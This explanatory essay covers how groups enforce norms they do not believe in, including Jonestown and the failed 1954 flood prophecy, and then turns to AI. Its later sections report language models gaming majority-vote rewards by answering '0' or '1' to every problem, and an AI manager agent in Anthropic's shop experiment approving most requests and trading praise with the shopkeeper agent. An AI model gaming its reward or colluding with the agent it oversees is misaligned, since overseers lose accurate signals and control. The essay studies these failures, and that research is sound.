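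Five believers scattered at random among 995 opponents had almost no effect. But when the same five were neighbours, nearly everyone ended up obeying and enforcing the rule. Opponents who live next to three believers feel a pressure of 3/8, which is enough to turn about two thirds of them into enforcers. Their neighbours then see three enforcers and join in, and the rule spreads outwards. Once everyone nearby obeys, the believers can stop enforcing the rule because opponents now enforce it for them. Adding an equal number of opponents who never gave in didn't stop the spread.

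Ties to people further away did stop the rule from spreading. When the researchers replaced more than about 1% of the links between neighbours with links to random people elsewhere on the grid, the rule spread less often and less far, and above 10% it didn't spread at all. On the original grid, two people two steps apart can have three neighbours in common, so three enforcers can put pressure on both. With random links, they may share only one. One enforcer is enough to make a weak opponent obey the rule, but not to make anyone enforce it. Distant contacts also give people a more accurate idea of how few others support the rule.

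This suggests that outside friends can protect a group from bad rules. But the distant contacts in the model are members of the same population whom the rule hasn't reached yet, whereas members of a real sect may have learned to ignore outsiders. Outside ties that would have stopped a rule from spreading may also be too weak to end it once everyone enforces it. At that point, the rule is stable even when everyone can see everyone else, because nobody wants to be the first to break it.

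In another version of the model, people who had enforced the rule for long enough came to believe in it, and this made the rule collapse. The converts no longer had to prove they were sincere, so they stopped pressuring others, and eventually about two thirds of the population disobeyed. This result depends on the assumption that lukewarm believers rarely enforce the rule.

Close ties may also help people discover what others really think. Centola and colleagues cite a study by Kitts (2003) of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, where students enforced dietary rules in public, broke them in private, and overestimated how much others supported them. Members judged that support more accurately in cooperatives that encouraged close contact, because people told their friends about their lapses. Centola and colleagues' model does not include such confessions between neighbours.

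### Wine, vinegar and a meaningless essay

The model assumes that people will enforce rules they don't believe in. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested this in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* with students who thought they were tasting wine with five other people, who were actually computer simulations. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and the researchers had added vinegar to wine C. Four of the simulated tasters praised A and rated B even lower than C. The student then rated the wines, and afterward the fifth simulated taster rated A and B equally.

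Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 rated B below A. Some of them may have been guessing, since another 11 rated B above A, contrary to the group. Everyone then graded the other tasters' skill. The researchers told half the students that these grades would be public and the other half that they would be private. Among the students who had gone along with the group, those grading in private gave the dissenter better grades than the tasters they had agreed with, while those grading in public did the opposite.

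A second experiment used a deliberately meaningless essay, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who judged it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. Those who had first seen four favourable reviews and had to answer publicly gave it an average of 2.73. As in the first experiment, the students who praised the essay favoured the other admirers over the lone critic when their grades were public. When the grades were private, they treated the admirers and the critic about equally.

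Since students were randomly assigned to grade in public or in private, the difference is good evidence that they were performing for an audience. They were strangers who would probably never meet again and could criticize each other without consequences, so Willer and colleagues expect stronger effects among people who depend on their group. But there was a limit to what students would pretend. In a pilot study with 18 participants, they rejected the simulated tasters' praise of the vinegary wine.

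False enforcement is worthwhile only if it convinces people. In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had praised the meaningless essay in public. They guessed that his private opinion of it was 7.7 out of 10 if he had also given a critic of the essay a low grade, and 6.3 if he had graded the critic and a fellow admirer equally. But Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, reply that real audiences are often quick to suspect that people enforce rules to hide their own deviance. If members of a group learn to distrust its loudest enforcers, people with doubts have less reason to imitate them.

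### Sacrifice and dependence

Insular groups often ask a lot of their members. The anthropologist Richard Sosis, who has studied communes, explains strict demands as a costly signal. Someone who only wants free meals is unlikely to give up his savings or follow tiresome rules, so members who do can trust each other more. Willer and colleagues suspect that heavy demands also make members with doubts more afraid of looking insincere, because sincerity matters so much in these groups. Religious, military and professional groups that demand great sacrifices may therefore be especially prone to false enforcement.

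Willer and colleagues mention Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in November 1978 after he told them to drink poison. Jones had previously held rehearsals in which people drank without knowing whether the drink was poisoned. When one member, Christine Miller, publicly argued against drinking the poison, others shouted her down. Some of them may have been hiding their own doubts, but Willer and colleagues admit that nobody can find out now.

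Most groups also need money from outside. If members have ordinary jobs, their employers can limit how strangely they behave, and a commune that sells furniture has to make chairs that strangers want to buy. But this outside pressure works only while members have something to lose. Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, lost his job in December 1954 because he kept telling people that a flood was coming. A few days later, when the flood was due, he told a doubting friend how much he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." By punishing him, the university had removed one of his last reasons to listen to people outside the group.

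### When a prophecy fails

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. Their classic 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails* reports that when neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began to seek converts. It attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with the facts, and argues that winning new believers made the old belief feel true again.

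If insular groups typically kept believing a prediction after its date passed and nothing happened, facts would be a poor check on them. The evidence against the prediction could hardly be clearer, yet members' reassurance of one another would outweigh it.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that, contrary to the book, the group had been recruiting all along. Laughead sent a letter about the prophecy to more than fifty editors. The book says nobody published it, but a magazine printed it in September 1954. Before the flood was due, the researchers themselves described a "vigorous attempt to sell" the prophecy to some teenage boys. On Christmas Day, after the prophecy had failed, an observer saw no sign of recruitment. Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically.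 She later taught new followers under another name. Kelly checked 24 books of her teachings, and none defends the prophecy or the message that explained its failure.

The researchers had also changed what they were studying. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he encouraged this. On the night the saucers failed to come, he made fun of her first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead went after him and said he couldn't afford to doubt. Riecken then came back and announced that his own doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write the message about the light. She might have thought of something similar without Riecken, but the best-known example of a group rescuing its own belief came just after an admired member, who was only pretending to believe, gave her his approval.

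Kelly concludes that every major claim of the book is false and that the authors deliberately misled readers. The papers support much of this, but some points are less clear. Members did take the new message to the press, and they held on to it for at least a few days. Kelly found no sign that Laughead or his wife ever formally gave up the prophecy. The group also broke up while the authorities were questioning Laughead's sanity and the police were taking an interest in Martin's house, and the 1956 book attributes the breakup to such pressure. Martin's later silence suggests that the failed prophecy mattered more than the pressure, since she had years to revive it among people who trusted her.

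Other groups also seem to have suffered from failed predictions. A Pentecostal group that researchers observed did not begin to seek converts after its predicted catastrophe failed to happen. A Baha'i group became smaller and less enthusiastic after a similar failure. Jehovah's Witnesses survived several failed dates but recruited less after them. Scholars of new religions had often concluded that most such groups survive, but Kelly argues that they mainly studied survivors, which are easier to find. He rechecked five groups that an influential review had counted as survivors. Two had fallen apart immediately, a third had lost many members, and the fate of a fourth was impossible to verify.

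The members with the most doubts usually leave first, which can make a group more extreme. Suppose ten members have levels of commitment from 1 to 10, with an average of 5.5. If the three least committed leave, the average rises to 7, although nobody has changed their mind. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "evaporative cooling". The arithmetic is sound, but Yudkowsky's essay on the subject relied on *When Prophecy Fails*, as a LessWrong post about Kelly's paper points out. Several people left Martin's group before the final deadline, and the core that remained did not hold out for long either.

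After Martin's prediction proved false, she and the Laugheads went on studying messages from aliens. They still had an audience, because other people who believed in UFOs took such messages seriously and admired claims like hers if they weren't tied to a date.

### When the group is right

Most of what groups admire can't be proved wrong as plainly as Martin's prediction of a flood. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argues in his essay "Morality is Scary" that status games can lead a group to adopt almost any values. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his short posts, he writes that the vast majority of people don't use careful reasoning to work out what is right and instead "are playing status games with other focal points". A focal point is something people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. It could be piety, courage in battle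 or knowledge of rare wines. Once the group has settled on it, a member who admires something else loses status, so few people want to be the first to change.

Our liking for approval makes this worse if Byrnes is right that people come to want what their friends admire. But "almost arbitrarily" may be too strong. Sznycer's studies of pride suggest that some qualities earn respect nearly everywhere, and Willer's students would not praise vinegar. A group that admires something ruinous may also run out of members or money. Dai's claim is hard to disprove, because almost any behaviour can win status somewhere.

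If he is right, the society that condemns an insular group also got its values from its own status games, so its disapproval is weak evidence that the group is wrong. In 1776 the Quakers of Philadelphia resolved to expel members who would not free their slaves. Many of their neighbours respected slaveholders and could have seen the Quakers as a sect whose members admired each other for an odd scruple. Outsiders may also enforce a rule they don't believe in. Centola and colleagues mention research finding that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated how many other whites supported segregation.

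Evidence can sometimes show whether a rejected view is right. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and far fewer mothers died. Many of his colleagues rejected his explanation, but anyone could check the death rates. The Quakers who opposed slavery had no such figures, because no measurement shows that slavery is wrong. People who notice a danger before everyone else are in a similar position. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai talks about "illegible problems", extremely important problems that hardly anyone has recognised. For a while, people working on such a problem can get informed approval only from each other, so they will look very much like a clique.

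An outsider who can't judge a group's beliefs can still look at how its members come to hold them. If members say the same things in private as in public, they probably aren't just performing for each other. If they can leave without losing their home, income and friends, those who stay probably want to be there. These signs can expose a group held together by fear, but sincere people can still be wrong. Some signs can also mislead. Harsh treatment of dissenters usually counts against a group, yet the Quakers expelled people for disagreeing about slavery.

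Dai responds to uncertainty about what is right by trying to protect our ability to do the best thing once we have worked out what it is. By that reasoning, a society can gain from tolerating strange groups that don't harm anyone, since one of them may have noticed something everybody else has missed. This argument doesn't help much with a gang that steals cars, but the gang's victims can already say what is wrong with it.

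## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

When people check their beliefs only against one another, it is hard to work out afterwards how they came to agree on something absurd. Researchers can watch this process more easily in a language model, because they can reward the model purely for agreeing with itself and count its mistakes at every stage of training.

The model writes many solutions to the same problem, often 16 or 32, with enough randomness that they differ. A program collects the final answers and treats the commonest one as correct, although nobody has checked it. Each solution $y$ then gets the reward

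$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its answer is the commonest one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the program moves on to other problems.

This method needs no answer key, which is useful because answer keys are expensive to write and don't exist for problems that nobody has solved. The vote is also a fairly good guide. If a model gets a problem right 70% of the time and makes different mistakes otherwise, the most common of 32 answers will almost certainly be right. The model can learn from the vote because it is then more accurate than a typical solution.

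### From better maths to "1" for every problem

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, took a model that already specialised in maths, trained it on three sets of problems, then tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three sets, it did as well as the same model trained with true answers.

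The third set, DAPO, was harder and had about 17,000 problems. The model improved for 400 to 600 training steps and got about three quarters of the way to the accuracy that training on the true answers produced. Then it quickly got worse. By step 1,200 it answered every problem with a few random words followed by the number 1. Its reward jumped just as its accuracy collapsed, so anyone who watched only the reward would have thought the model was improving. Shafayat and colleagues point out that always giving the same answer earns a model the highest possible reward.

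Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw the same thing happen with a smaller model and science questions. Voting helped for a while, but the model collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, every sampled solution to the problems they show ended in "0" and earned the full reward. The working was still sound. For a problem about a sugar solution, the model reached the right answer, 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, show a model that added 109 and 33, got 142, and concluded that the sum was 0. The vote counts only final answers, so these models could still work problems out correctly and be rewarded for ignoring the result. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had warned that a model could game a majority vote by answering "0" to every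 maths problem.

In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models with extra training in maths improved under majority voting. The model that Shafayat and colleagues used also had such training, but it still collapsed eventually. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) describes another maths model whose agreement reward rose almost to the maximum while its true reward fell nearly to zero. Extra training therefore probably delays the collapse without preventing it.

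### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

The method works even though the vote is often wrong on hard problems, and training then rewards a wrong answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why this does little harm at first. Each training step combines the rewards from many problems, 256 in their main experiment, into one adjustment of the whole model. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it, and the rest comes from the other problems.

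In the first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined adjustment still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. The wrong votes pushed the model in different directions and mostly cancelled out, while the right votes pushed it partly in the same direction. If a batch grows from 16 problems to 256, that shared push grows 16-fold, but the sum of unrelated errors grows only about fourfold.

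Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels. Reversing up to 30% of the labels at random left the direction of the adjustment unchanged, but reversing the same share by a fixed rule based on solution length changed it badly. They conclude that the number of errors matters less than whether the errors push the adjustment in the same direction. Training with true answers still gave better final results than training with votes.

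A model that answers "0" to everything makes nearly the same error on every problem. Once a model begins to do this on many problems, adding more problems to the batch no longer cancels the error. This helps explain how a method can work well early on and fail completely later.

### Two judges who earn points for agreeing

Suppose Anna and Ben separately judge the same questions, each with four possible answers, A to D. Each of them is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong answer 10% of the time. They earn one point whenever they agree. If both are honest, they agree when both are right or both make the same mistake, which happens

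$$0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.52$$

or 52% of the time. If both always answer A, they agree 100% of the time and never have to read a question.

Honesty can still last for a while. If Ben is honest and the right answers fall equally often on each letter, Anna would agree with him only 25% of the time by always answering A, so she loses by switching alone. But suppose Ben begins to answer A automatically on a share $e$ of the questions. Anna then does better by always answering A if

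$$0.25(1-e) + e > 0.52(1-e) + 0.25e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e > \frac{0.27}{1.02} \approx 26\%$$

Below 26%, the points for agreement pull Anna back towards the truth, and above 26% they pull her towards A. Once she goes along with A, Ben has even more reason to do the same.

The tipping point is much lower on harder questions. If both judges are right only 40% of the time and pick each wrong answer 20% of the time, honest answers agree 28% of the time and the tipping point falls to about 4%. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that their model collapsed sooner on harder problems. When they trained it only on the easiest third of DAPO, it did not collapse in three passes through the problems. They could choose that third without an answer key by keeping the problems on which the model agreed with itself most.

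### Peer prediction

Economists and computer scientists studied this problem long before anyone trained a language model by majority vote. *Peer prediction* is a method of rewarding people's reports by comparing them with other people's. It is meant for cases where nobody can easily check the truth, such as students grading one another's essays. In the simplest version, a student earns a reward if the grade she gives an essay matches the grade given by another student chosen at random, which is almost the same rule as the majority vote.

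Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that such schemes always allow a worthless outcome as well as an honest one. If no other student bases their grade on the essay, a student gains nothing by reading it. In some experiments with people, participants reported truthfully, but in one they settled on uninformative answers.

More elaborate schemes try to give honest answers the highest score by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. If Anna and Ben always answer A, they agree every time, but chance alone would produce the same agreement, so their score is $1 - 1 = 0$. If they are honest, they use all four letters equally often and would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, so they score $0.52 - 0.25 = 0.27$.

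The models can still beat the scheme by picking whichever answer is longest. If the longest answer is equally often A, B, C or D, they agree every time and score $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Gao and colleagues base their argument on signals like this that are easy to observe. Students grading an essay can quickly see its length or its grammatical mistakes, and a scheme based only on their grades can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind that works without prior knowledge of what people are likely to observe can guarantee that honesty always earns the highest score.

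*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without access to the correct answers. The method compares several models' answers to tell better answers from worse ones. The result of Gao and colleagues gives some reason for caution if those models share a superficial habit. A penalty for repeating "0" might teach a model another such habit, answering with the largest number in the question.

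### The price of a spot check

Someone who knows the truth can check some of the answers. Suppose that for a share $p$ of the questions, Anna and Ben earn 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that they still earn points for agreement on the rest. They don't know in advance which questions someone will check. An honest judge is right on 70% of the checked questions, and one who always answers A is right on 25%. Honesty pays better if

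$$0.7p + 0.52(1-p) > 0.25p + (1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{0.48}{0.93} \approx 52\%$$

Checking more than half of the answers would defeat much of the purpose of relying on agreement.

A fine for wrong answers makes fewer checks necessary. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points when someone checks it, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{0.48}{0.48 + 0.45(1+L)}$$

With a fine of 9 points, checking about 10% of the answers is enough. But honest judges also make mistakes, and this fine makes them lose an average of 2 points per check. They may refuse the job unless they also get a fixed fee.

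Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme that doesn't reward students for agreeing with each other. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a few of the essays. Students earn a reward for matching those grades and a flat payment for all other essays. Anna and Ben then gain nothing by coordinating, so if honest grading took no effort, any chance of a check would be enough to encourage it.

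Honesty usually does take effort. If reading a question properly takes effort worth 0.09 points, the flat payment requires checks on $0.09/0.45 = 20\%$ of the questions. If agreement also earns points, the checks must outweigh those too, so the share rises to $0.57/0.93$, or about 61%. Gao and colleagues prove that the flat payment requires fewer checks than any applicable peer-prediction scheme they knew of would when combined with checks. The trusted grades can contain some errors, as long as they are unbiased and informative. Gao and colleagues had used such a system for peer grading in a large class over three years, and report that it worked well.

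The advice does not carry over directly to a language model. Training compares the rewards of different solutions to the same problem, so a flat reward for all of them teaches the model nothing. Developers who followed the advice would in effect be training the model only on the problems they had checked. They may lose less by this than one would expect. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, a small maths model trained on just eight problems with true answers gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard test, and a run with 2,048 problems was no better on average at the same stage. A general-purpose Llama model gained only 10.8 points from eight problems, and such models needed at least 512 problems for much of their learning to carry over to new problems.

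Shafayat and colleagues used true answers in another way, to decide when to stop training. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, tested the model on them during training, and kept the version that did best. A small sample was enough for this, but the tests did not affect the reward, so they could not give the model an incentive to be honest.

### Preventing and reversing the collapse

Without intervention, a model rewarded for agreeing with itself soon settles on one answer to a question. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, counted a question as decided once one answer had a 95% probability. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and no other answer took the lead on any of them. When two answers are close at the start, luck in the first few votes can decide between them. In a simulated example with ten options, the answer that began in second place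 won 30% of the time.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, asked how much pressure towards variety it would take to change this. In a simplified model with $n$ possible answers, they add a pull of strength $c$ towards giving every answer the same probability. If $c$ is below $1/n$, the model always ends up favouring one answer. If $c$ is above

$$\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

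even a collapsed model goes back to varied answers. For ten answers, the two limits are 0.10 and 0.28. Between them, the outcome depends on the starting point, so it takes less pressure to prevent a collapse than to reverse one. They tried this on a small language model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. Allowing for the size of the voting groups, the theory predicted that a collapsed model would recover at 0.243. As they slowly increased the pressure, it recovered at or very near that value in all four runs.

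For ordinary maths problems, they used a bonus for rare answers. In a group of eight solutions that has nearly collapsed, seven give the same answer and one differs. The odd one out misses the one-point reward, but its bonus is larger by $c \log 7$, so it comes out ahead if

$$c > \frac{1}{\log 7} \approx 0.51$$

They set $c$ to 0.6 and trained a model on 128 problems, chosen so that its first vote was wrong on half of them:

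| | Before training | Voting only | Voting with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible problems that collapsed to one answer | – | 66–79% | under 2% |
| At least one of 32 solutions is right | – | 56% | 71% |
| A single solution is right | 35% | 48% | 37% |

The bonus kept right answers available but made a typical solution worse. It also can't correct a wrong majority, because it favours any rare answer, right or wrong, so choosing the right one takes some other source of information. When a separate model picked the best of 32 solutions, it was right on 57% of the problems if the solutions came from a model trained with the bonus, 53% if they came from one trained without it, and 60% if they came from the untrained model. On these problems, people with a good way to check answers would have been better off skipping the training.

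*Co-rewarding* tries to make the vote harder to manipulate. In one version, another model rewords each question, and the majority answer to the reworded question serves as the answer key for the original, and vice versa. In a second version, the key comes from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes much more slowly than the model in training. On average, the methods beat other ways of training a model on its own judgements by 3.31%. These are the scores of one model trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems, in percent:

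| Test | Before training | Majority vote | Slow teacher | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27.8 | 91.7 | 94.0 | 87.2 |
| MATH500 | 72.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 86.6 |
| AMC (competition) | 20.9 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 61.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 3.8 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 24.6 |

The slow teacher even beat true answers on the easiest test, but did clearly worse on the harder ones. The version with reworded questions still collapsed on the DAPO problems. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that these problems were harder to reword in varied ways. Rewording also can't expose a model that answers "0" to everything, since it will answer "0" to the new wording too.

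The teacher version stayed stable in all their experiments. A teacher that slowly copies its student could still pick up the student's flaws if training went on long enough. Shafayat and colleagues avoided this by taking all the votes from the original model before training began, so the votes could neither worsen nor improve. In *Co-rewarding*, a teacher that never changed scored 88.4% on GSM8K, compared with 94.0% for the teacher that was updated.

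Other repairs change how the vote works. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to problems on which almost all the solutions agree, and uses a more careful way of voting. This raised one model's average score from 51.6% to 53.3%. Training with true answers raised it to 78.7%, but that is an upper limit because those were the answers to the test itself. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also reward solutions whose intermediate steps point consistently towards their own final answer. That should count against a solution whose steps lead to 142 but whose final answer is 0. But the model itself estimates where each step is leading, so such a solution might still be rewarded if the model predicted 0 from the first line.

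Training a separate checker on the majority's answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the checker can learn the majority's mistakes, as *TRUER* (2026) points out. Taking more samples identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but doesn't help if that answer is wrong. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews several such safeguards and notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Search engines had the same difficulty with link farms until they started their rankings from pages that someone had checked.

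### One model and no bargain

A model that answers "0" to everything is only partly like a clique that has stopped caring about the truth. Anna and Ben each have to wonder what the other will do, whereas the 32 solutions all come from one model and can't see one another. They make no promises and couldn't punish one another for giving a different answer. Training changes all future solutions at once, so there is no difficult period in which one judge has switched to A and the other has not.

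This is reward hacking by a single system rather than collusive hacking by a group, so measures that stop people from enforcing deals, such as a secret ballot, would be useless here. It provides little evidence about whether an AI would enjoy unearned praise, since the reward is only a number the training program uses to adjust the model.

The judges in the example also work out which strategy is rewarded most, which the model did not need to do. Some solutions happened to end in a common answer, training made those answers a little more likely, and each further vote reinforced them. A group of people could reach empty agreement in the same way, with each member repeating whatever was last well received and nobody proposing a deal.

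## AI agents that judge and praise one another

Developers build teams of *AI agents*, which are language models that can take actions such as sending messages or placing orders, and sometimes put one agent in charge of another. If agents tend to approve of each other even when nobody has asked them to, a supervising agent will prevent fewer mistakes than its owners may expect.

### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

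In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its language model, Claude, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shopkeeper, called Claudius, found products, set prices and took orders from staff over Slack, a messaging service. It lost money, partly because it gave out discounts and free items too easily.

*Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of Anthropic's experiment with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Claudius now had newer versions of Claude, better tools and a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. Cash also declared that it must approve every financial decision and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%.

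Claudius often asked its manager, Cash, for permission to go easy on a customer. Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved roughly 89% of them. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash's management.

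The way Cash reached its decisions is better evidence that it was too soft than its approval rate alone, since a good human manager might also grant most of a sensible employee's requests, and Claudius may have stopped sending its weakest ones. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with the founders of Andon Labs, Axel Backlund recalls that Cash was strict at first. Then Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would agree to make an exception, and after some more messages the two would hold the same view, even though the founders had told Cash as forcefully as they could to put profit first.

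Cash and Claudius, the two agents, whose business consisted of a few vending machines in offices, also praised each other. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash celebrated going from nothing to $527 in under 13 hours, along with an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", and Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement".

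There is little sign that Claudius and Cash had a deal, although their exchange looks like Anna and Ben's arrangement. Claudius gained nothing when a customer got a refund, and nothing suggests that Cash would have refused more requests if Claudius had praised it less. The customers benefited, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. Lukas Petersson, the other founder, guesses that the models remain helpful assistants underneath, whatever their instructions say. When two of them talk for hours, their own messages crowd out the other information they have, and they go back to acting as helpful assistants. Cash was therefore more like the Harvard teachers who raised grades out of kindness than like a member of a ring.

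### Why procedures helped more than the manager

A customer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for January's onions. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds. Neither agent saw a problem until a staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan. Cash's review hadn't helped, probably because both agents ran on the same underlying model. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

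A set of procedures was among the most useful changes. In the first phase, Claudius often answered a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both before replying. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both were now realistic. The inventory system always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item, and a new tool let it collect payment before placing an order. A supplier's price is an anchor in the sense used for Anna's department, because it stays the same no matter how warmly two agents agree about it.

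Clothius, a third agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was also more successful than the manager. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was separate from Claudius's. Clothius didn't have to approve anyone's work, and customers could see whether it had made the hat they ordered.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, and staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for bargains. The weeks with losses largely disappeared, but without a controlled experiment, nobody can say how much each change contributed. Stricter instructions also ended most of the night-time chats, so the agents' mutual enthusiasm was fairly easy to suppress once someone had noticed it.

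Newer models seem to have changed the relationship as well. In the podcast, Backlund says that Cash and Claudius now divide the work and that Claudius is less likely to quote prices that are too low. They also quarrel, as when Cash recently told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and reported the purchase just after the instruction arrived. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed and that they would have to talk about its job.

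### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Cash and Claudius had a shop to discuss, but researchers have also tested AI agents without assigning them a topic. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, describes experiments in which researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked.

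In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness and their own existence, then thanked and praised each other at length. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity, often with emojis, Sanskrit words or nearly empty messages. In 200 such conversations, every transcript contained the word "perfect", on average 45 times. One transcript used the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says that it arose without intentional training.

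Even in automated safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began by planning a secret network on the dark web and finished by writing verses about a gateless gate.

A rough model may help to explain why two copies go so much further than a copy and a person. Suppose that each reply is $g$ times as warm as the message it answers. After $n$ replies, the warmth is

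$$w_n = g^{\,n} w_0$$

If both copies answer with 10% more warmth than they receive, then $g = 1.1$, and after 30 replies the messages are about 17 times as warm as at the start. If Claude instead talks to a reserved person who returns only 80% of the warmth, each exchange multiplies the warmth by $1.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$, and the conversation cools down. So a habit that most users would barely notice can dominate the conversation when both speakers have it. These numbers are invented, and real messages can't get warmer forever.

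When the researchers allowed the copies to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still thanked each other profusely but usually stopped before the spiritual part. In the rough model, the messages would have become only twice as warm by then. Ending early is weak evidence that the copies weren't seeking praise, since an agent that wanted as much praise as possible would have had a reason to stay. Anthropic later asked Claude to interpret the transcripts, and it described the states in them as positive and joyous. That description doesn't show that the copies had steered the conversations towards those states.

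*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of results from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares how several versions of Claude end such conversations. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns:

| Model | A common way to end | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Ecstatic affirmations | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Single emojis | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emojis | 57% |
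| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Discussing why they can't stop | 55% |

The ecstatic ending disappears from version 4.5 onwards. Copies of Mythos Preview still exchange gratitude late in a conversation, but they usually remain coherent and talk in circles about how hard it is to finish. Since one company's models changed this much within a few versions, whether AI agents fall into mutual rapture depends on how developers train them, including in ways the developers did not plan.

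### Habits and rewards

Anthropic had finished training the models before it connected them, so one copy's praise did not act as a training reward for the other and could not change what it had learned. Each message affected only the next replies in the same conversation. The habit of praising may still have come from training. If human raters prefer warm and encouraging answers, a model learns to give them, and it may keep doing so when no rater is present. Anthropic suspects that the shop agents' soft decisions came from their training to be helpful.

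The test for a deal between Anna and Ben, in which one of them stops praising the other, would be harder to interpret with AI agents. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so it might become less warm simply because the conversation had. To find out whether an agent was trading praise, researchers would have to give it something to gain from the trade, then remove the gain and see whether its praise changed.

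A habit stays about as strong as training left it, and better instructions can restrain it, as they did in the shop. But if agents are rewarded with one another's approval, each round of training can strengthen whatever behavior earned that approval.

### Models that mark each other's answers

Agents can also express approval as a score, which is easier to compare with the truth than a compliment is. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models from different companies tested one another. Each model wrote 35 questions, all 12 answered all 420, and the other 11 models marked each answer from 1 to 10, giving 55,440 marks. The models also marked their own answers, but these marks did not count towards the ranking.

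To test whether the marks reflected accuracy, the researchers repeated the procedure with questions that had known answers. The correlation between a model's average mark from its peers and its accuracy was 0.904 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 0.873 on a set of maths problems. The models' marks for themselves correlated less strongly with accuracy, at 0.538 on TruthfulQA, and most models rated their own answers more highly than their peers did.

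These are averages over hundreds of questions, so many errors cancel out. Single marks are less reliable. One of the researchers graded 540 answers to questions the models had written, and those grades had a correlation of only 0.52 with the peers' marks. The models also had no web access while marking, which made it hard for them to check answers about recent events.

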